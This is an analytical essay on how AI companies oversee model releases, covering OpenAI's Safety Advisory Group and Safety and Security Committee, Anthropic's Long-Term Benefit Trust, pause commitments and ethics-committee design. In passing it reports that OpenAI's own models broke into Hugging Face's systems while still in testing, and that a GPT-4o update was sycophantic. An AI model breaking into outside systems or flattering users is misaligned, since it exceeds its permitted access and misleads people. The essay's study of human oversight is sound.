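Under Anthropic's mid-2025 policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer approved training and deployment decisions jointly with the chief executive, and had to tell the board about serious breaches of the policy. Anthropic had appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, to the role in October 2024. A founder who leads the company's science knows the models well and can easily get colleagues to listen, but is also close to the work under review and has a large stake in its success. Anthropic has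 since revised the policy.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence for each launch that the framework covers, and can recommend the launch, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then makes the decision.

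The same person appoints the group's members and its chair, for terms of one year, so an adviser who causes difficulty can expect to lose their place within a year without anyone having to dismiss them. OpenAI states that its leaders can decide without the group and that the group cannot "filibuster". Under the framework, the group must also keep its recommendations as targeted and undemanding as the risk allows. In the group's favour, OpenAI records the group's reasoning, and any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. The board can also reverse a decision, with help from a safety committee of directors.

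Google DeepMind has described a Responsibility and Safety Council co-chaired by its chief operating officer and its vice-president for responsibility. A chief operating officer has the authority to carry out decisions, but is also one of the executives who run the business.

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful models before release. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board. Microsoft at first disputed this, then confirmed it. A product team can bypass such a board, whatever its formal powers, if the team can run a "test" with real users without counting it as a deployment.

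| Role | Who appoints | Formal power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic (mid-2025 policy) | The company | Approval, jointly with the chief executive | The person named in 2024 also led the company's science |
| Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI | Chief executive or delegate | Advice | Leaders can decide without it |
| Responsibility and Safety Council, Google DeepMind | Not public | Unclear | A senior business executive shares the chair |
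| Deployment Safety Board, Microsoft and OpenAI | The two companies | Review before release | Microsoft ran a test without it |

Little is public about who sets these people's pay or who could remove them, so nobody outside the companies can answer all six questions put to Fernhill. On the available evidence, none of the four roles is as independent of management as internal audit is supposed to be.

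### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group depends on others to gather evidence. Much of that work belonged to the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The team's leadership had been unsettled. In April 2025 its former head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, moved to a team working on healthcare. OpenAI explained that it had put all safety governance under the advisory group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. By December the company was advertising for a new head of preparedness, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still listed the head of preparedness among the people who could propose changes to it.

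In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. Agarwal left the same month, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

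In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and had divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI reportedly described this as streamlining before a public share sale. But a spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

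Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, gives both versions and acknowledges that The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when the article was updated. Both sides agree that separate senior people now handle separate kinds of risk, but disagree about whether those people still make up a team.

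That disagreement is partly about a word, but it also has practical consequences. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now had a full view of the risk. This would matter for a model that is good at both hacking and AI research, because two specialists could each find their own part of the risk tolerable. OpenAI's answer is in effect that Jain has that full view. Whether one executive can have it depends on how much time and staff she has for the task, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

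In the structure Chen announced, the head of safety systems reports to an executive responsible for both research and safety. That executive can require researchers to fix a fault immediately, which a separate safety department may not be able to do. The same executive also has to settle any conflict between a safety test and a research deadline, and may do so alone, leaving no record of the conflict.

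In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after finding that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The 2025 framework required the company to halt further development of such a model until it had specified good enough safeguards. In that version, OpenAI also expected to revise the framework before any model reached the threshold, so the rewrite is not suspicious in itself. But the advisory group only recommends changes, and the leaders whom the framework restrains decide whether to make them. OpenAI did slow its own work that summer. According to Constantin, it paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold.

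### How close a reviewer should be

Glaese's double role raises a difficulty that the tests of independence leave out. A reviewer who works apart from the developers is freer to object but may not hear about odd results that nobody wrote down. The expert testers who felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update had used the model themselves, while an auditor reading the automated scores would have seen nothing wrong.

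The three hurdles make it possible to compare different arrangements. The figures below are again invented.

| Reviewer | Spots the fault | Raises it | Company acts | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the product team | 80% | 40% | 70% | 22% |
| Distant auditor | 30% | 95% | 80% | 23% |
| Reviewer who works with the team but answers to the board | 70% | 85% | 80% | 48% |

The insider and the distant auditor do about equally badly, for opposite reasons. Using both would catch about 40% of faults if they tended to miss different ones. The third reviewer does better than the pair, but only if answering to the board keeps the reviewer willing to speak. The E-Settle experiment gives reason to doubt this, because people in it favoured their own side even on fixed pay. If daily contact with the product team reduced the third reviewer's willingness to raise faults from 85% to 40%,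 the company would again fix only 22% of faults and the advantage would be lost.

A company can try to give assessors an insider's access while limiting their loyalty to the company. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. An assessor who hopes to be hired by the company later has a reason to be agreeable, and cooling-off periods address this incentive, which pay rules miss. The right to publish matters even more, because assessors who can't overrule anyone can still make it embarrassing for the company to ignore their warnings.

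Rotating reviewers is another common remedy, but knowledge is lost with each move, and rotation isn't enough on its own. Gujarat's three-year limit, for example, didn't keep its auditors honest. Fernhill could have its reviewer join the product team in the first week of a project and move to another product after a year or two, and the board could rate the reviewer throughout. Under that arrangement, the reviewer would have known about the leaks early enough to ask for a repair that didn't threaten the launch date.

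## Boards and committees that can stop a release

Even a reviewer who answers to the board can usually object to a release but not stop it. Some AI companies have given a board committee or an outside trust power over the executives who decide on releases. But the committee members or trustees may learn of a danger too late to act, or may have too much to lose by acting.

### Five tests of a veto

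Suppose Fernhill's board forms a safety committee of three directors and gives it a veto over every launch. The committee next meets on 14 October, two weeks after the customer-service agent goes live. The chief product officer writes in the committee's briefing that the agent "protected customers' privacy in 99.8% of conversations". One member owns Fernhill shares, and another runs a chain of shops that buys Fernhill's software at a discount. None of the three has staff to investigate the other 0.2%. If they still refused the launch, the full board could replace them the next morning.

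This committee has a veto on paper. To have one in practice, it would need to pass five tests.

| Test | Question to ask | A repair for Fernhill |
|---|---|---|
| Timely information | Do members hear about dangers while they can still act, and from someone who doesn't want the launch? | The evaluation lead sends them the full test results two weeks before any launch |
| A standard that excludes profit | May members weigh lost sales against harm? | They decide only whether the risk to customers is acceptable |
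| Members with little to lose | Would a refusal cost them money, business or a position? | No member owns Fernhill shares or buys from Fernhill |
| Staff of their own | Can they check what managers tell them? | One full-time analyst and a budget for repeating tests |
| No easy override | Who can reverse the decision, replace the members or change the rules? | The board can remove a member only by publishing its reasons |

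The product team's incentives also depend on what happens if the committee does nothing. If Fernhill can't launch without the committee's approval, a late briefing delays the launch, so the product team has a reason to send it early. If the launch goes ahead unless the committee objects, a late briefing helps the product team by leaving the committee less time to object.

A veto gets harder to use as a release becomes more important to the company. A committee that can delay an AI agent by three weeks may be unable to cancel the company's main product, because far more people would have a reason to fight that decision.

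### When OpenAI's staff defeated its board

In 2023 the board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. On 17 November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he had not been "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Investors pressed for his return. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

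Altman got his job back without going to court. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss him, and they owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. But they couldn't make anyone work for his successor, and an AI company without its researchers is worth very little. The staff also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

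Their motives were probably mixed. Some may have been loyal to Altman, and others may have thought the board was wrong and had explained itself badly. The threat would have worked equally well whatever their reasons.

The crisis is weaker evidence about vetoes over releases. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal, although some reports gave safety as part of the reason. Dismissing a chief executive also threatens the value of everyone's stock. An engineer with $2.4 million of stock would lose $1.2 million if a boardroom crisis halved the share price, but only $24,000 if a delayed release lowered it by 1%, and few people would resign over the smaller loss.

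Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue that the board achieved the opposite of what it wanted. Altman stayed, while the directors most concerned about safety left, as did leading researchers who shared their concern. Those events did happen, but nobody can know how OpenAI would have developed if the board had done nothing.

### The attorneys general's conditions

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and 26% of the shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions.

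OpenAI set out these terms in a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025). The most important concern the Safety and Security Committee, a group of the Foundation's directors who oversee how the company develops and releases models. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same terms. A year later, the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed how far OpenAI had complied with them.

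| Condition | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| On safety and security, company directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests | In the company's charter |
| The committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it | The committee has formally requested two delays |
| The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board | Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, is chair and sits only on the Foundation's board |
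| A second Foundation director stays off the company's board, within a year | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge | No public sign of staff for overseeing the company |
| The company reports publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | None published by early September; the first was due around the end of October |

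Not For Private Gain complained in September that OpenAI had not yet named the second director. Christiano announced the appointment on 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). Stokel-Walker confirms that Christiano attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. Christiano, a researcher who helped develop a standard method of training chatbots, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Choosing someone who says this publicly suggests that the committee did not want only agreeable members.

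### Testing the Safety and Security Committee

The rule that only the mission counts is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, whose directors may trade safety against profit. But OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity, which is broad enough for directors to still take profit into account. A director could sincerely argue that an early release serves humanity because it speeds up medical research or because the revenue pays for safety work.

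The Foundation's wealth adds to this temptation. Not For Private Gain puts the Foundation's stake in the company at close to $200 billion, so a release decision that took 5% off the company's value would cost the Foundation about $10 billion. Under the memorandum, directors may not consider this loss in safety decisions. But the Foundation plans to spend its money on causes such as curing diseases, so a director may see the $10 billion as lost medical research rather than as a stockholder's interest.

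The rule also covers only "safety and security issues", a term OpenAI has not publicly defined. It isn't clear, for example, whether the committee would have had authority over the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which involved no weapons or hacking.

The chair, Kolter, has strong formal access to information. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives whatever the directors receive. However, this gives him the same access as the board, not the same access as the staff who run the tests. In 2026 OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and the committee couldn't have acted on the break-in before the company knew about it. Staff had noticed earlier warning signs, and Not For Private Gain points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone passed these on to the committee.

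A veto over releases could not have prevented that incident, because the models were still in testing. The committee also oversees development, but development has no launch date on which managers must ask for approval. To intervene during development, the committee needs staff who can notice a problem among thousands of routine decisions.

All the committee's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation had hired people to make grants but nobody, as far as the public record shows, to help the committee oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety". The memorandum gives the Foundation a way to get help, and the Foundation's board decides any disagreement with the company about what staff the Foundation reasonably needs.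 But most of that board's members also sit on the company's board.

This overlap also affects the members' stakes. All the members except Kolter and Christiano have a seat on the company's board to lose. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are important enough as customers for OpenAI to feature them on its website. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, but says of directors on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The memorandum requires conflict-of-interest policies and yearly training for these directors, and the company's own chief compliance officer helps give the training. It does not bar committee members from owning OpenAI stock.

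Abolishing the veto quietly would be difficult. The Foundation has to warn the attorney general before making any important change to the committee's authority, and both sides would have to agree in writing to end the memorandum. Changing who sits on the committee looks easier, because the memorandum regulates only the position of its chair. Fried suggests that OpenAI might also ask the attorneys general to relax the terms if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

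Not For Private Gain is a critic of OpenAI's restructuring. The people who wrote its report work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and for Encode AI, and they regard the whole restructuring as a loss for the public. They base their point about staffing on a lack of public evidence, and OpenAI may have given the committee help that it hasn't announced. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how many people work for the committee.

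### Two requested delays

The best evidence that the committee affects releases is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Kolter said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", that its requests for more data had held up other releases, and that nobody had resisted.

Kolter gave this testimony under oath, and few AI companies have anything comparable. It shows that the committee doesn't simply approve whatever it receives. But Kolter had an interest in describing a committee that works, and he didn't say in the testimony which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what the committee was worried about. His description would fit a three-day delay to finish a report as well as a three-month delay to repair a dangerous fault.

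The lack of resistance may mean that executives respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays that caused them little trouble. The requests that brought no formal refusal may also have been more useful. If a company needs a committee's approval, the committee can hold up a release without anyone having to lose an argument, by waiting for another test before it finishes its review.

It is hard to establish whether OpenAI needs approval before a release. The memorandum refers to an "effective approval right", which suggests that it does, but also to a power to halt releases, which suggests that a release can go ahead unless someone halts it. OpenAI and the Foundation agreed to put the details in a contract, which they haven't published.

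### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI delayed a far more prominent model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes the delay as OpenAI's decision, so it is unclear who inside the company made it. The chief executive or a delegate decides on releases, but the Safety and Security Committee can overrule an approval.

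If Altman held the model back, the delay shows that he was willing to wait on that occasion, but not what would have happened if he had been unwilling. If the committee insisted against his wishes, its veto passed a much harder test than anything in Kolter's testimony. Altman may also have delayed the model because he expected the committee to refuse it. A veto can work this way without being used, but an outsider would see only an executive behaving responsibly.

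The cost of the delay would show how hard the test was. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $50 million a week and the company holds it back for four weeks. If 90% of that $200 million in business is still there when the model comes out, the company loses only $20 million for good, and the rest arrives late. (These are not OpenAI's figures.) The permanent loss comes from customers who move to a rival during the wait, and fewer will move if rivals are slowing down too. OpenAI's delay came during a wider push in the industry to slow development until safety measures caught up, so it probably cost less than the same delay would have a year earlier.

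OpenAI's delay in 2026 showed that it can postpone a major model under pressure. But employees only had to wait for a launch, whereas the board's actions in 2023 required them to accept a new chief executive and a threat to their savings. The delay therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's committee could prevail if most of the staff stood to lose a lot of money.

Christiano wrote that people should judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results". A short public record of each delay, with its date, the reason for it and who asked for it, would help them do this. OpenAI could leave out technical details that would help an attacker.

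### What Anthropic's trust controls

Anthropic's safeguard is less direct than OpenAI's committee, which can stop a release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the directors, who supervise the executives who decide on releases.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it didn't consider that enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form allows directors to put the public interest ahead of profit but gives them no incentive to do so. Directors have reason to please whoever chose them, so those chosen by the trust rather than by shareholders should have reason to please the trustees.

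Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, divides the votes among several groups.

| Holder | What the holder can vote on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| Seven co-founders, through one special share | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining directors | None from the special share, but the founders also own ordinary shares |
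| Other employees, through a special class | Certain limited matters | None from these shares |
| Public shareholders | At most 49.9% of the vote on most other matters | Yes |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The trust does better than OpenAI's committee on personal stakes. The prospectus describes it as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees", so a trustee shouldn't lose money when a release is late. Four of its five seats were filled in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist.

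Anthropic's trustees have reputations of their own and don't need the company's approval. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. That may be acceptable because their main task is to choose directors, but it would be a serious weakness if they had to judge for themselves whether a model was dangerous. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and notes that Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees.

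The trust is less able to act quickly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that under the prospectus the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they learned on Monday that Anthropic would release a dangerous model on Friday, they could advise the directors to stop it. If the directors refused, the trustees would have to agree to remove some directors and find replacements, and the new board would then have to overrule the chief executive. Power over appointments works best long before a crisis, by influencing what directors think they were hired to do.

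Even the directors' role in a release is uncertain. Frazier found no explicit requirement that executives leave such decisions to the board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board does have a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both. They have the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, so they may consider lost revenue, which OpenAI's directors must ignore.

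The right to fill most of a board's seats also does not always give a majority of votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the company's board in early October, before the share sale. The trust could fill four of the seven seats but had left one empty, so it had three directors and there were three others, including the founders Dario and Daniela Amodei. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could break a tie. The trustees could have gained a majority by filling the empty seat.

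### The votes that can override the trust

When Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust, its lawyers included a provision that allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) called this "a kind of failsafe" for shareholders and explained that the required majority would grow as the company's technology became more powerful.

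Since the share sale, insiders seem best placed to override the trust. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. The trust's agreement is not public, as loops points out, so outsiders can't fully check how such a vote would work.

This arrangement protects the trustees from public shareholders, who might otherwise vote to remove a trust that kept delaying profitable models. It gives less protection from the people who build those models. By Lichtenberg's figures, each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the sale, each stake would be worth about $21 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would still leave each of them with about $4 billion. Many employees also hold stock. OpenAI's staff had to threaten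 to resign to defeat the board in 2023, but Anthropic's staff may be able to do something similar by voting their shares.

The requirement could also work in the trust's favour. If both groups must agree to override the trust, employees who joined Anthropic because of its mission could block an attempt by the founders to do so. Much would depend on whether their concern about AI outweighed their financial stake in the company when they voted.

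Fried considers some form of override a strength. He and Reiter compare AI companies with Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker. Unilever bought the company in 2000 and accepted independent directors who could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission and were very hard to remove. In 2021 the directors decided to end sales in Israel through the local licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever investments. In 2022 Unilever bypassed the directors by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream there, and it later separated from its ice-cream business.

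Fried concludes that guardians who know they can be removed will push the company in their direction without going too far, and so may keep their influence longer. He was describing Anthropic's rules as they stood before the October prospectus, when investors could remove the trust. His argument is reasonable for disagreements that allow a compromise, such as three more weeks of testing. It is less reassuring for a model that shouldn't be released at all, because a trustee who backs down to avoid removal lets the release go ahead. The evidence is also limited, since the comparison covers only three companies and one of them is an ice cream company.

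The founders' special share lapses once their voting group has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date. The trust may therefore gain much more power after the people who helped choose its first members have left.

### A promise to pause

Companies can also commit in advance to stopping, so that nobody has to persuade them to stop when a release is due. Anthropic once committed to pausing if its safeguards fell short, whatever its competitors did, but it removed that commitment in February 2026.

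Anthropic argues that a pause by one company does little good if the others carry on. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as expressing the same view. Anthropic is willing to act alone in letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants other measures to slow AI development to apply across the industry. It also tells investors that it plans to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed.

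The strength of this case depends on how rivals respond. Imagine four companies that each have a 2% chance a year of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8%

If one company pauses and the other three continue as before, the total risk falls from 7.8% to 5.9% (1 − 0.98³). That removes about a quarter of the risk, at enormous expense to the company that pauses. But customers, researchers and investors may move to the other three, which might then work faster and take more risks. If each rival's risk rises from 2% to about 2.7%, the total returns to 7.8% and the pause has achieved nothing. Pausing alone therefore makes sense only to someone who expects a small response, and a company with a great deal to lose from a pause has an obvious reason to expect a large one.

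Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic's prospectus for playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Investors want to know that a company won't suddenly stop selling its product. But if Anthropic's leaders would accept a costly pause, the prospectus was the place to warn shareholders, who could otherwise complain later that nobody had told them.

The calculation also leaves out what a commitment does inside the company. With the old promise in force, an evaluator who found the safeguards inadequate could point to a rule the company had already accepted. Without it, the evaluator has to show that stopping would do some good even though rivals are continuing. Anyone who wants the release can nearly always object that they are.

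Anthropic could recover part of the benefit by making a conditional promise that names the level of danger at which it would pause, the companies that would have to pause with it, and the evidence it would accept that they had done so. An evaluator could then check whether the conditions had been met, and a rival would know what it had to match.

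## How to design an ethics committee

A company can appoint an ethics committee to judge whether projects are ethically acceptable, and can make its decisions either advisory or binding. The committee can consider systems that are objectionable even when they work exactly as designed, where no test can settle whether the company should sell them. Release vetoes and promises to pause deal instead with how dangerous a system is.

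### When the system works and people still object

A chain of shops asks Fernhill for software that listens to its call-centre staff and tells managers which employees sounded irritated that week. Fernhill's risk reviewer can measure how often the software mistakes a sore throat for anger, and whether it does worse with some accents. A more accurate system would make fewer false reports, but it would also make it harder for employees to hide their feelings from the manager who sets their shifts, so accuracy alone doesn't determine whether Fernhill should supply it. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned most systems that infer workers' emotions from their voices or faces. Britain has no equivalent ban, so Fernhill has to decide for itself whether to supply the software to British customers.

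A police force then offers £3 million a year for a version of the agent that reads public posts and lists the people who organise protests. Fernhill's lawyers confirm that the contract is lawful. One committee member might argue that the police could prevent violence this way, and that a software company shouldn't overrule elected lawmakers. Another might answer that people will stop organising peaceful protests if they expect to end up on a list, and that a company needn't help with everything the law allows. More testing wouldn't resolve their disagreement, but they might still agree on conditions, such as searching only for named suspects and deleting everyone else's data after 30 days.

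Someone at Fernhill will have to judge whether a deployment is right or wrong, even though nobody is an expert in that the way an engineer is an expert in data leaks. Without a committee, that person will be the chief product officer, whose sales target makes £3 million hard to refuse. A sceptic could argue, with some justification, that a committee merely replaces an executive's opinion with five other people's, but a committee can also consult the people affected and write down reasons that others can compare with its next decision.

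### Five choices

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the design into responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision rules and resources. Schuett and his colleagues reason about the options without testing them, and consider the topic understudied. They think that most ethics boards support or duplicate work done elsewhere in a company. This is a fair description for the large-scale accidents and misuse they concentrate on, which a risk function should already cover. It is less true for the call-centre software, because checking whether software works is a different job from deciding whether employers should have it.

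The committee could advise directors on strategy, review launches, help with risk assessments, interpret the company's principles or hear from whistleblowers. Members who advise on strategy depend on the directors' goodwill, so they may save their objections for the biggest disputes. Members who review every launch have more influence but soon feel the same deadline pressure as the product team. Helping with risk assessments can add to the problem of many hands, because other teams may then check less carefully.

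An ethics committee's legal structure can be internal or external. Employees on an internal committee can more easily learn what is going on, but after refusing a project they go back to work for managers who wanted it, and those managers may be able to disband the committee. An external body can sign a contract that makes its decisions binding. Some companies use both kinds. *SCOR* (2025) notes that the software company SAP has an outside advisory panel and an internal committee. An external body with only one client still depends on that client to survive. If it served five companies, losing one would cost it only about a fifth of its income, but it might compete for clients by being lenient.

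Membership is where money matters most. Unpaid members have no fee to lose, but few people can give much time for nothing. Axon, which makes police equipment, paid the members of its former board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting, or $15,000 for the two regular meetings. Reappointment can matter more than the fee itself. Imagine a member who earns £20,000 a year for a three-year term that the company can renew. If voting against a favoured project cuts the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%, the vote costs the member, on average,

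0.3 × 3 × £20,000 = £18,000

If members serve a single longer term with no renewal, they can't lose reappointment by opposing the company, whatever their fee. However, the company loses experienced members sooner, and the contract would still need a cooling-off period before any of them could take a job there. Schuett and colleagues add that removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, and that members should never be removed because of their decisions.

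Decision rules can decide a case. If a committee of nine needs a two-thirds vote, or six members, to act, four objectors can stop a launch that requires the committee's approval, but even a majority of five can't stop one that goes ahead unless the committee objects. Attendance matters too, because three people can carry a decision on a committee of seven with a quorum of four.

Even a binding decision has limits, because a company that breaks its contract with an external committee may only have to pay damages. An advisory committee has to rely on publicity, which a broad confidentiality agreement prevents. The company could then tell customers that an ethics committee had reviewed the product, while members who voted against it had to keep quiet. A narrower agreement would protect customers' data, security details and trade secrets, and give each member an explicit right to publish a dissent.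 Executives may tell these members less for fear that it will be made public. Giving the company a short time to remove secrets, but not opinions, from a dissent before it is published would ease that fear.

A committee needs money, information and outside expertise. A company that funds the committee directly can use next year's budget to influence this year's decisions, so Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect funding, such as a trust that the company fills several years ahead. They warn that a company can withhold information, delay it, or bury it in long documents. Managers' reports may be too favourable and whistleblowers' reports too harsh, so members need to check one against the other, which takes staff or a research budget.

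### Research ethics boards

American universities and hospitals can't start most federally funded research on people until a research ethics board, called an institutional review board, approves it or grants an exemption. The board needs at least five members, including at least one who isn't a scientist and one who has no other connection to the institution. Members can't vote on projects in which they have a stake. The institution's leaders can stop a study the board has approved, but they can't start one it has refused. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal research money, so its leaders have a financial reason to back the board, whereas Fernhill's leaders have no such reason to back an ethics committee.

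These powers haven't made the boards consistent. In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, Green and colleagues (2006) sought approval for the same study at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted it from full review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Most of the revisions only changed the wording of consent forms, but twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants. Getting all the approvals took 19 months and about 4,680 hours of staff time, or 109 hours per clinic.

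Part of the reason may be that boards, like the US drug regulator, get more blame for approving too much than too little. Federal rules now require most studies with several American sites to use a single board. This prevents contradictory answers, but every site then follows any mistake that board makes.

Paying for reviews risks making reviewers too lenient. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates on behalf of Congress, sent a made-up plan for testing a surgical gel to three commercial ethics boards that charge for reviews. Two rejected it and one approved it. A sponsor choosing among the three would have had a reason to prefer the board that approved it.

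It is also unclear how much good the boards do. Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, found plenty of evidence that boards differ, but no study that measured how well they protect participants. The lack of such studies is weak evidence against the boards, because the harm from a study that never took place can't be counted.

A company that copied the American rules for research ethics boards word for word would miss the questions it most needs to ask, because under those rules boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying what researchers learn. A board could check that volunteers in an emotion-recognition study had consented, but it wouldn't ask whether employers should use the result.

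Stanford University tried to fill this gap with a separate panel that reviewed the social effects of AI research before the university released grant money. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein et al., 2021) reports that 58% of the researchers surveyed thought the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. Researchers who hope for more grants have a reason to be polite about the process, but the arrangement is clever because the panel met them early, when designs were still easy to change, and they had to take part to get the money.

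### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created its Oversight Board to review decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Under the Board's bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), Meta pays into a trust and can't take the money back. The trust funds a separate company, which pays the members and employs the staff. Meta chooses the trustees, who appoint new members from candidates the Board has approved.

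Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total. Renewal is automatic for those who have done the work in their contract, and the trustees can remove a member only for breaking the code of conduct. A member who rules against Meta therefore risks very little personally. Published decisions include dissenting views without naming the dissenters, and members may comment only through joint statements. Anonymity protects members from threats, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether any particular member always sides with Meta.

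The rulings of Meta's Oversight Board are binding only on individual posts, which Meta must restore or remove within seven days unless that would break the law. Meta must respond publicly to the Board's wider recommendations within 60 days but can reject them. The Board cannot review WhatsApp or private messages, and Meta can decline requests for information that it considers unnecessary for a decision. Meta changed its fact-checking and moderation policies in January 2025 without the Board's input, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*.

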